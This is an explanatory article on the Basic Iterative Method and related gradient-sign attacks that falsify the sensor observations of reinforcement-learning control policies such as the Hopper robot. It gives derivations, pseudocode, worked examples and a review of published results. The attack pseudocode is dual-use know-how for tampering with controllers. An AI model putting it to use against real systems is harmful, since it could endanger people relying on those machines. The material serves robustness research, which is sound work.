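# The Basic Iterative Method for Adversarial Perturbations against Continuous Control Policies

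## Control policies, observations and worst-case perturbations

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) finds a small change to a neural network's input that harms its output as much as possible. It moves the input in many small steps along the sign of a gradient, and after each step it clips the input values to keep them within a set distance of the originals. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as an attack on image classifiers. Researchers have since applied it, mostly as a close variant called projected gradient descent (PGD), to control policies, which are networks that read sensor values and output motor commands.

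In reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that maps an agent's observation to an action. Control is continuous when the actions are real numbers, such as a torque or a steering angle, and discrete when the agent picks from a small set of options, such as the buttons of a game controller. A small perturbation of the observation often leaves a discrete action unchanged, but it usually changes a continuous action at least slightly. The attacker tries to make that change large and harmful.

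### One agent in its loop

A standard test case is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in the physics engine MuJoCo. Three hinges connect its torso, thigh, leg and foot, and its task is to hop forward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, in the documentation for the Gymnasium library of test environments, describes what the agent and simulator exchange.

At each time step the policy receives 11 numbers. Five describe the pose: the height of the torso in metres, and the angles of the torso and the three joints in radians. The other six are velocities, two of them in metres per second and four in radians per second. The policy answers with three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the hinges. The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new observation and a reward,

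$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\|a\|^2,$$

where the 1 is a bonus for staying upright, $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $a$ is the vector of torques. The torso starts at a height of about 1.25 m. An episode ends early if the height drops to 0.7 m or the torso tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction; otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

The torque penalty can reduce the agent's return by at most 3 points over a full episode. A hopper that stays up and averages 2 metres per second scores about 3,000 points, but if it falls at step 200, it loses roughly four fifths of that. An attacker therefore gains far more from tipping the robot over than from making it waste effort, and the margin before a fall is only 11 degrees.

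Walker2D, another common test body, adds a second leg. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, its observation has 17 numbers, its action has six, and the episode ends if it leans more than one radian.

### Deterministic policies, Gaussian policies and critics

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its refinement TD3 train deterministic policies, which return one action for each observation. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) train stochastic policies, which return a probability distribution for each observation and sample the action from it. In continuous control, this distribution is normally a Gaussian.

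An attacker who falsifies an observation can change only the parts of the action distribution that depend on it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) writes the Gaussian policy as $\pi(a|s) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_s, \Sigma_s)$, with mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$. In the paper's PPO agents, a network computes the mean from the observation, while the covariance is the same in every state. A false observation can therefore change the mean but not the covariance. In SAC, the network usually sets the covariance too, so a false observation can also make the agent's actions more or less random.

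In both kinds of continuous policy, the action or its mean varies smoothly enough with the observation to give an attacker a useful gradient. Discrete policies can lack this property. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked game-playing agents that always took the highest-scoring action. For these agents, the gradient of the attack's loss was zero at almost every input, so the researchers had to use a smoothed version of the choice to compute the attack.

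Many of these algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate the return, which is the sum of rewards $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the two standard definitions. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. DDPG trains a critic for $Q$, while PPO normally trains one for $V$.

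An attacker may want the critic after training, even though the policy no longer needs it, because a critic for $Q$ estimates which actions would lead to low return in the current state. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) used DDPG's critic this way in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. Their argument assumes that the agent has trained well enough for its $Q$ values to be close to optimal, and they acknowledge that nobody has proved this for deep networks in general. Zhang and colleagues found that relying on the critic from training could be "sub-optimal or impractical".

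### Why small changes can add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) adds that the altered input should still look natural; a person may see no difference between an altered picture and the original. Control has no correct labels, so the nearest equivalent is an observation close to the true one that makes the policy choose an action with a lower return.

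Neural networks can be quite tolerant of accidental noise but fail when much smaller changes are chosen on purpose. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered images of handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. An adversarial distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

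To say that a change is small one needs a measure of size. BIM uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. For a perturbation $\eta$ with $n$ coordinates,

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The permitted observations fill a box that extends by $\varepsilon$ on either side of the true value along every axis. The bound applies to each coordinate separately, so changing one coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ does not reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

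Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed what follows for a single linear unit, which multiplies its input $x$ by a vector of weights $w$. A perturbation changes the unit's output from $w^\top x$ to $w^\top x + w^\top \eta$. To make the added term as large as possible inside the box, the attacker raises every coordinate whose weight is positive by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every coordinate whose weight is negative by $\varepsilon$; in symbols, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every coordinate now pushes the same way, and the output grows by

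$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget per coordinate has stayed fixed while the effect has grown in proportion to $n$.

Random noise lacks this coordination. If a coin toss decides whether each coordinate goes up or down by $\varepsilon$, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size (one standard deviation) is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when all weights have equal magnitude. The worst case is $\sqrt{n}$ times this typical size. The table shows the results for a unit whose weights are all 1 or −1 and a budget of 0.01. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, each observation of Humanoid, a simulated human figure, contains 348 numbers. The Atari agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments read four frames of 84 by 84 pixels at a time.

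| Input | Coordinates | Worst-case change | Typical random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.11 | 0.033 | 3.3 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 0.17 | 0.041 | 4.1 |
| Humanoid | 348 | 3.48 | 0.187 | 18.7 |
| Atari, four frames | 28,224 | 282 | 1.68 | 168 |

The argument is much stronger for images than for joint angles. Pattanaik and colleagues noted that the earlier attacks on trained agents they reviewed had all used image inputs, and that people had attributed the vulnerability of images to their high dimension. By that reasoning, Hopper should be fairly safe, since its observations have only 11 numbers. If Hopper is vulnerable anyway, the damage must come largely from something other than dimension. One possible cause is a policy that reacts steeply to its inputs (large $m$ in the formula). Another is time, because the attacker can choose a new perturbation at each of up to 1,000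 steps, and the body is already hard to keep upright.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are markedly less linear along the direction of Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack than along random directions. This counts against a strict reading of their argument, based on the attack's success, that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. The attack can still work, but a gradient computed at the clean input may be a poor guide near the edge of the box, which is a reason to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient.

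### The trouble with units

Unlike pixels, the coordinates of a Hopper observation have different units, so using a single $\varepsilon$ for metres, radians and radians per second needs some care. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) lists a maximum-norm budget of 0.075 for Hopper. If this is in raw units, the attacker could misreport the torso angle by more than a third of the tilt that ends the episode. The same 0.075 would be negligible for a joint velocity, which can range from −10 to 10 radians per second.

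An early paper, *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* by Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, argued that a fixed step in every coordinate suits images but can cause scaling issues in physical systems. It therefore perturbed the observation by a multiple of the full gradient instead of its sign. The concern is sound, but the remedy is doubtful because the gradient also depends on the choice of units. If the torso's height is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, a sign step of the same numerical size moves it a hundredth as far. A full-gradient step moves it a ten-thousandth as far, because the gradient also shrinks a hundredfold. Rescaling the coordinates before the attack addresses the problem more directly, as Pattanaik and colleagues did by normalising the state to lie between 0 and 1. With either kind of step, a reported perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing how the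 coordinates were scaled.

### What the attacker may do

In all the attacks relevant here, the attacker replaces the observation of the true state $s_t$ with a false one, $\hat{s}_t$, that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in any coordinate. The policy receives $\hat{s}_t$ and chooses an action. The environment applies that action to $s_t$, which the attacker has not changed, and computes the reward from what actually happens. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that drives into a wall because it plans its route from a faulty GPS position.

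Taken literally, the attacker is an intruder who alters observations between the sensors and the controller. Zhang and colleagues also offer a milder reading, in which the attacker represents the worst case of ordinary measurement error and $\varepsilon$ is how far a sensor reading can be off. The result is then a pessimistic bound, since there is no particular reason to expect real sensor errors to be the ones that harm the policy most.

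The attacker also knows the victim's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute exact gradients. This white-box assumption favors the attacker, and Kurakin and colleagues adopted it mainly for convenience, so that they could run all their experiments on one existing classifier. Without it, the attack is weaker but can still work. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one game-playing policy and applied them to another. The perturbations did less damage than a white-box attack when the two policies came from separate training runs, and less still when they came from different training algorithms, but even then they significantly reduced performance in most games.

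Wu and colleagues list five targets for attacks on reinforcement learning: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Three other kinds of attack are easy to confuse with attacks on observations. An attack on actions leaves the observation accurate but alters the command the policy sends to the motors. An attack on dynamics changes the physical system, as when Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adversary to apply destabilising forces to the robot. A hostile opponent is another player whose behaviour misleads a victim even though the victim's sensors are accurate. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an opponent that won by kneeling in the centre, and did far worse against victims that could not see it.

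### From images to joint torques

Adversarial perturbations reached control policies within about four years of their first appearance in image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013 and found their examples with a fairly slow optimisation routine, although Kurakin and colleagues also credit Battista Biggio and others with test-time attacks on machine learning models from the same year. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation, and in 2016 Kurakin and colleagues extended it to BIM by repeating the step and clipping the result each time. Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to trained policies on four Atari games in February 2017. A perturbation limit of 0.001, on brightness values from 0 to 1, often cut the agent's score by half or more, even though the change was too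 small to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. The same year, Mandlekar and colleagues perturbed TRPO agents on four continuous-control tasks in MuJoCo, including Hopper and Walker, and in December Pattanaik and colleagues published their critic-based attack on DDPG. Neither attack was BIM in the strict sense, because Mandlekar and colleagues did not take the sign of the gradient, and Pattanaik and colleagues bounded the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of its largest coordinate.

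## How the Basic Iterative Method builds a perturbation

At every iteration, BIM uses the sign of the gradient to choose its step because the attacker's budget limits each component of the perturbation separately. If the budget limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the best small step would follow the gradient itself.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Let $J(x)$ be the quantity the attacker wants to increase, where $x$ is the network's input. For a classifier, $J$ is usually the training loss on the correct label, which rises as the network gives that label a lower probability. A policy needs a different $J$, but the derivation works for any function with a gradient.

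Close to the clean input, $J$ is approximately linear in the perturbation $\eta$:

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x).$$

The attacker cannot change $J(x)$, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\eta_i|$ at or below $\varepsilon$. The sum has the same form as the change in a linear unit's output, with the slopes $g_i$ in place of the weights, so the best perturbation again follows the signs:

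$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x)),$$

and the predicted gain is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. This is FGSM, as Goodfellow and colleagues derived it.

The size of a slope doesn't affect the step, so a coordinate with a slope of 0.01 moves as far as one with a slope of 10. Size would matter under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, because a large change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. The best perturbation would then be $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*.

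For logistic regression, FGSM is exact because the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM raised the error rate to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

The linear formula is only an approximation for a deep network, and FGSM relies on it over the whole distance $\varepsilon$. Dong and colleagues point out that the approximation may fail when the perturbation is large, and the tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* also suggest this.

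### Many steps with clipping

BIM makes the same kind of step repeatedly, with a smaller size $\alpha$, and computes a new gradient before each one. Kurakin and colleagues define it for an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ as

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big\}.$$

Their clipping function acts on each pixel value separately. If $X$ is the original value and $X'$ the proposed one, the result is

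$$\min\{255,\; X+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\varepsilon,\; X'\}\}.$$

The maximum raises any value below the lower limit, and the minimum reduces any value above the upper limit. With $\varepsilon = 16$, a pixel that starts at 100 can end between 84 and 116, and one that starts at 250 can end between 234 and 255. The limits are set from the original image rather than the previous iterate, so the perturbed image stays within them however many steps the attack runs.

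The limits 0 and 255 belong to 8-bit images and mean nothing for a joint angle. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, a report on a software library of attacks, writes the clip with the budget alone, as $\min(\max(x', x-\varepsilon), x+\varepsilon)$. That form suits a state vector, although the library itself requires inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and networks that output class scores. For an observation $s$ with $n$ coordinates, the whole attack is:

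```
inputs: s      the true observation, a list of n numbers
        J      the quantity to increase, a function of the observation
        eps    budget per coordinate
        alpha  step size
        N      number of iterations

x = copy of s
repeat N times:
    g = gradient of J at x
    for i = 1 to n:
        x[i] = x[i] + alpha * sign(g[i])        (sign(0) = 0)
        x[i] = min(max(x[i], s[i] - eps), s[i] + eps)
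return x
```

The environment does not advance while this loop runs, and the policy acts only on the final $x$. Each iteration needs one gradient computation, so the attack takes about $N$ times as much computation as FGSM. With $N = 1$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon$, it is FGSM. If some coordinates have hard limits, as Hopper's joint velocities do at 10 radians per second in either direction, the attacker can add a second clip to keep them within those limits, just as image attacks clip pixel values to between 0 and 255.

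### A worked example in two variables

Suppose that an observation has two coordinates, the clean input is $(0, 0)$, the budget is $\varepsilon = 1$, and the attacker wants to maximise

$$J = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 3\,x_1x_2 .$$

Raising either coordinate alone increases $J$. The last term lowers $J$ when both coordinates move in the same direction and raises it when they move in opposite directions. The gradient is $(1 - 3x_2,\; 0.5 - 3x_1)$.

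The gradient at the clean input is $(1, 0.5)$. Both components are positive, so FGSM raises both coordinates by the full budget and reaches $(1, 1)$. The linear approximation gives $J = 1.5$ there, but the true value is −1.5, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the observation unchanged.

BIM with $\alpha = 0.25$ takes a different route:

| Iteration | Point | J | Gradient at this point | Next step |
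|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | raise both |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.1875 | (0.25, −0.25) | raise x₁, lower x₂ |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, −1) | raise x₁, lower x₂ |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.1875 | (1.75, −1.75) | raise x₁, lower x₂ |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 2.25 | (2.5, −2.5) | lower x₂; the clip holds x₁ at 1 |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.875 | (3.25, −2.5) | lower x₂; the clip holds x₁ at 1 |
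| 6 | (1, −1) | 3.5 | (4, −2.5) | none; the clip holds both |

The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM, to $(0.25, 0.25)$. The slope in $x_2$ is $0.5 - 3x_1$, which is negative when $x_1$ exceeds one sixth. The second step therefore lowers $x_2$, and from then on the interaction helps the attacker.

The end point has the highest $J$ in the box, 3.5. $J$ is linear in each coordinate when the other is fixed, so its maximum must lie at a corner, and the other three corners give −4.5, −1.5 and 2.5.

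BIM's gain comes from recomputing the gradient after each step, which lets it change direction. Small steps alone are not enough. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, $J$ never rises above 0.1875, so an attacker who kept the first gradient would have gained almost nothing, even by stopping at the best point.

BIM is not guaranteed to find the maximum. It is greedy, meaning that it always follows the current slopes, and Dong and colleagues warn that such an attack can easily end in a poor local maximum. The example has one at $(-1, 1)$, where $J$ is 2.5 and every slope points out of the box. An attack that came close to that corner would stay there, so the result can depend on the starting point.

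### The original test on images

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on Inception v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked all 50,000 validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. BIM changed each pixel by 1 per iteration and ran slightly more iterations than needed to reach the edge of the box, for example 20 at $\varepsilon = 16$.

FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Larger budgets had little further effect up to $\varepsilon = 32$, after which accuracy fell slowly to almost zero at 128. This last decline is weak evidence of the attack's quality, because perturbations that large make the images unrecognisable to people too. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48 and stopped improving beyond that. The plateau matters little in practice for hidden attacks on images. The researchers limited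 their later experiments to budgets of at most 16, which a viewer perceives as slight noise, if at all.

The same paper contains evidence that BIM was missing adversarial images within its reach. It introduces a second iterative attack, the least-likely-class method, which has the same step size, clipping and number of iterations but pursues a different goal. The attacker looks up the class $y_{LL}$ that the network considers least probable for the clean image, and then lowers the loss for that class:

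$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y_{LL}))\big\}.$$

The researchers designed the least-likely-class method to produce more interesting mistakes than BIM. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an attack that only pushes the classifier away from the correct class may just make it mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The new method was also far stronger. In samples of 102 random images at $\varepsilon = 16$, the classifier was still right on 28.4% of images under BIM but on only 1.0% under the least-likely-class method. Each method had its own sample, but chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap. Both attacks searched boxes of the same size, so many of BIM's failures must have come from its objective and search procedure, not from real robustness in the classifier.

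Dong and colleagues later reported better results for the same attack. Iterative FGSM, their name for BIM, fooled Inception v3 on 100% of their test images, against 72.3% for FGSM. The two papers used different images and step sizes, which may account for part of the difference. In both, the iterative attack was stronger than FGSM when the attacker had the network's gradients.

### Printing and photographing the results

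Kurakin and colleagues then tested whether the perturbations would still work after the images were printed and photographed. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone under normal indoor lighting, and used QR codes in the corners to crop the photos automatically. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera.

They measured survival with a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after they are photographed. One experiment used random images, and another used images selected in advance because the digital attack on them succeeded with high confidence. The table gives the results at $\varepsilon = 16$, and its two accuracy columns refer to the random images.

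| Attack | Accuracy before printing | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks, so FGSM, the weakest on the digital images, was the strongest on the photographs. For every method, perturbations with smaller budgets were less likely to survive photography. At $\varepsilon = 2$, photography undid 61.1% of the successful FGSM attacks and 71.7% of the successful BIM attacks in the random samples.

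Selecting images on which the attack succeeded with high confidence raised BIM's destruction rate from 40.4% to 60.0%. This is surprising because one would expect a confident success to have a margin to spare, as was true for FGSM. The researchers suggest that iterative methods achieve high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" among pixel values, which a camera disturbs.

They also tested simpler distortions, one at a time, on 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast undid the attack in fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images, whereas blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid it in up to 80 or 90% of those from the iterative methods. This fragility should matter little to an intruder who edits a control policy's inputs just before the network receives them. It could matter more to someone who tampers with a sensor whose signal then passes through a noise filter, although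 we can't tell how much from image results. The paper ends by predicting attacks on other kinds of system, including reinforcement learning agents.

### One method, several names

Many papers call BIM iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. The name I-FGSM sometimes implies a particular step size. Dong and colleagues let the attacker either clip or set $\alpha = \varepsilon/N$, since $N$ steps of that length cannot leave the box. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) defines I-FGSM with $\alpha = \varepsilon/N$. With this step size, however, a coordinate that changes direction even once has too few steps left to reach the far side of the box. In the two-variable example, the attack would stop after four steps at $(1, -0.5)$, with $J$ at 2.25 instead of 3.5.

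Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves any point that leaves the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. If the region is a box, clipping each coordinate does this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) accordingly describes multi-step FGSM as "essentially" PGD on the negative of the loss.

Some papers nevertheless present projection as something that PGD has and BIM lacks. Two examples are *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the first paper on a widely used software library. However, the second paper's notation section states that projection in the maximum norm is equivalent to clipping, which undermines the distinction.

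In common usage, BIM and PGD differ in where they start. BIM starts at the clean input, while Mądry and colleagues started their PGD runs at uniformly random points in the box. Nicolae and colleagues implement BIM as PGD without the random start, and Kim's library has a switch for the random start. The PGD sample code in Kim's report turns it off, so anyone who copies the code runs BIM under the name PGD. The name of an attack in a paper on control is therefore weak evidence of where the attack started.

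The 2016 paper introduces BIM as an attack that raises the loss on the correct class without specifying which wrong class should replace it, and it gives the least-likely-class method a separate name and formula. This contradicts Nicolae and colleagues' statement that the original BIM aimed at the least likely class.

Another difference is when the attack stops. Tuna and colleagues call an attack BIM-A if it stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, and BIM-B if it completes all its iterations and pushes the input well past the decision boundary. BIM-A needs a clear test for success, which a change in torque doesn't provide unless the attacker sets a threshold, so BIM-B is the natural version for continuous actions.

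### Adding momentum

Momentum variants replace the current gradient with a running sum of past ones. In MI-FGSM, the version that Dong and colleagues proposed, each iteration computes

$$u_{k+1} = \mu u_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(u_{k+1}),$$

where $u_0 = 0$ and $\mu$ sets how much weight the older gradients keep. The division by the sum of absolute slopes prevents one iteration with an unusually large gradient from dominating the rest. With $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, because dividing by a positive number does not change any signs.

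Momentum is mainly meant to fool networks whose gradients the attacker does not have. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that perturbations from multi-step attacks transfer to other networks somewhat less well than those from single-step attacks. Dong and colleagues found mostly the same when they computed perturbations on each of four normally trained classifiers and tested them on the other three. I-FGSM did worse than FGSM in ten of the twelve pairings, and MI-FGSM did better than both in all twelve. For example, perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images with FGSM, 22.8% with I-FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM.

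When the attacker had the gradients, momentum made no appreciable difference. Both iterative methods succeeded on 98.5% to 100% of images on all four networks, which left almost no room for improvement. These results give little reason to prefer MI-FGSM for a white-box attack on a policy, though the two methods might perform differently against a harder target.

### Misprinted formulas

Published formulas for these attacks are not always reliable. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints FGSM without the sign function, which makes it a step along the raw gradient. Tuna and colleagues print a version of BIM that clips only the latest step and adds it to the clean input. As printed, this version discards its progress at every iteration and never moves a coordinate more than $\alpha$ from its clean value.

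Some other papers, such as *One Noise to Rule Them All* (Ergezer, Duong and colleagues, 2024), print BIM with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\alpha$. Each step is then as long as the distance from the centre of the box to its wall, so a coordinate can only take its original value or one of the two extremes. In the two-variable example, the attack would alternate between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ indefinitely. Ergezer and colleagues also report unusually weak results for BIM. On 25 rendered images of everyday objects, at their budget setting of 15, the classifier MobileNetV2 kept 35% accuracy under BIM but only 8% under FGSM. Oversized steps could make BIM weaker than FGSM, but the sample is small and the code may not match the printed formula.

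## Choosing the step size and the number of iterations for a given budget

Besides the budget $\varepsilon$, an attacker who runs BIM chooses the step size $\alpha$ and the number of iterations $N$. Each iteration moves a coordinate by at most $\alpha$, so after $N$ iterations it is at most $\alpha N$ from its clean value. Dividing this distance by the budget gives the ratio $\alpha N/\varepsilon$, which we can compare across papers that measure their inputs in different units.

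### How far a coordinate can travel

If the ratio $N\alpha/\varepsilon$ is below 1, no coordinate can reach the edge of the box, so part of the budget goes unused. If it is exactly 1, as it is when $\alpha = \varepsilon/N$, a coordinate reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. Clipping then has no effect, because no coordinate can move past the edge.

A higher ratio leaves room for changes of direction. Suppose that a coordinate moves a distance $w$ towards the wrong edge before it turns round. It must cover $w$ again to return to its clean value, and then another $\varepsilon$ to reach the right edge, so it needs

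$$\frac{\alpha N}{\varepsilon} \ge 1 + \frac{2w}{\varepsilon}.$$

A coordinate that goes all the way to the wrong edge ($w = \varepsilon$) needs a ratio of 3. In the earlier two-variable example, $x_2$ rose by 0.25 before turning, so it needed a ratio of 1.5, or six steps of 0.25.

Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and chose the number of iterations by the rule

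$$N = \min(\varepsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\varepsilon).$$

The last column of the table shows how many steps a pixel can take in the wrong direction and still reach the opposite edge. Each wrong step uses two iterations, one to take it and one to undo it.

| Budget ε | Iterations N | αN/ε | Wrong steps a pixel can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 16 | 20 | 1.25 | 2 |
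| 32 | 36 | 1.125 | 2 |

The researchers call the rule heuristic. They wanted enough iterations to reach the edge of the box, but few enough to keep the amount of computation manageable. Running 20 iterations on each of 50,000 validation images takes a million gradient computations for a single budget.

Above a budget of 16 the rule always leaves four spare iterations, so the ratio falls towards 1 as the budget grows. This could partly explain why BIM stopped improving at large budgets in their tests. It can't be the main reason for BIM's failures, because the least-likely-class method did much better with the same settings.

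### When the steps are too long

An attacker can raise the ratio by taking more steps or longer ones, but these are not equivalent. The two-variable example, $J = x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 3x_1x_2$ with a budget of 1, shows why. The table compares the original step size of 0.25 with three others.

| Step size α | J at αN/ε = 1 | J at αN/ε = 1.5 | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | stays at (1, −1) |
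| 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.5 | stays at (1, −1) |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | alternates between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | −1.5 | – | alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

With the two larger step sizes, the attack returns to the clean observation every second iteration, so more iterations don't help. The first step always leads to $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the slopes are $1 - 3\alpha$ and $0.5 - 3\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is greater than one third, both slopes are negative there, so the next step undoes the first. With smaller step sizes, the attack evaluates the gradient at a point where the two slopes have opposite signs, and it can then reach the corner.

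A milder form of the same problem occurs with a single coordinate. Suppose $J = -(x - 0.3)^2$, which has its maximum at 0.3, and $\alpha = 0.25$. The attack goes from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.5, and keeps alternating between those two values, so its final answer depends on whether $N$ is odd or even. Ordinary gradient ascent would slow down near the maximum because the slope is smaller there, but BIM uses only the sign of the slope, so it takes a full step however close it is.

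This oscillation does no harm if a coordinate's best value lies at the edge of the box, because clipping keeps the coordinate there. It matters when the policy's response curves enough that the best value lies inside the box. The coordinate is then off by less than one step, so a smaller $\alpha$ reduces the error.

### Ways to stop the oscillation

The safeguard that takes the least computation is to return the best point found instead of the last one. BIM already computes $J$ when it computes each gradient, so only the final point needs an extra evaluation. This protects the attacker from a bad final step but doesn't improve the search. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, it would prevent the attacker from ending up with −1.5, but the best point on the route is the clean observation.

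The attacker can also shorten the steps as the attack proceeds. The distance available is then the sum of the step sizes, $\sum_k \alpha_k$, which replaces $\alpha N$ in the ratio. An attacker who starts with a step of $\varepsilon/2$ and halves it every time can never reach the edge, because the steps add up to less than $\varepsilon$. In the two-variable example, this schedule breaks the cycle but converges to a point near $(0.5, 0)$, where $J$ is only 0.5. If the steps shrink more slowly, as $0.5/k$ at iteration $k$, the attack reaches the best corner, but it takes 31 iterations, compared with six for a constant step of 0.25.

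Adaptive methods shorten the step only when progress stalls. Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in the AutoAttack ensemble, checks at intervals whether the objective is still improving. If not, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far. It can therefore start with long steps without getting stuck in a cycle. *ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi et al.) describes AutoAttack as an extension of PGD that addresses its poor choice of step size, but also calls the full ensemble time-consuming.

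Their own proposal is a family of three attacks on trained agents. All three begin with a small random step. The first, iACADIA, then takes ordinary sign steps, and miACADIA adds momentum in the same way as MI-FGSM. The third, aiACADIA, drops the sign function and borrows its step from Adam, an optimiser that people normally use to train networks. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss divided by the sum of its absolute components, each iteration computes

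$$m_k = \mu_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\mu_1)\,g_k, \qquad v_k = \mu_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\mu_2)\,g_k^2,$$

and moves the observation by $\alpha\, m_k/\sqrt{v_k + \beta}$, where $\beta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The squares and the division apply to each coordinate separately. If a coordinate's slope keeps changing sign, the positive and negative terms in $m_k$ largely cancel, while the squares in $v_k$ do not, so the step becomes short. If the slope keeps its sign, the step stays long.

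The printed formulas omit the correction that standard Adam applies to its early iterations. With Adam's usual decay factors, 0.9 and 0.999, the first step would be about three times $\alpha$, so this attack's nominal step size is not comparable with BIM's.

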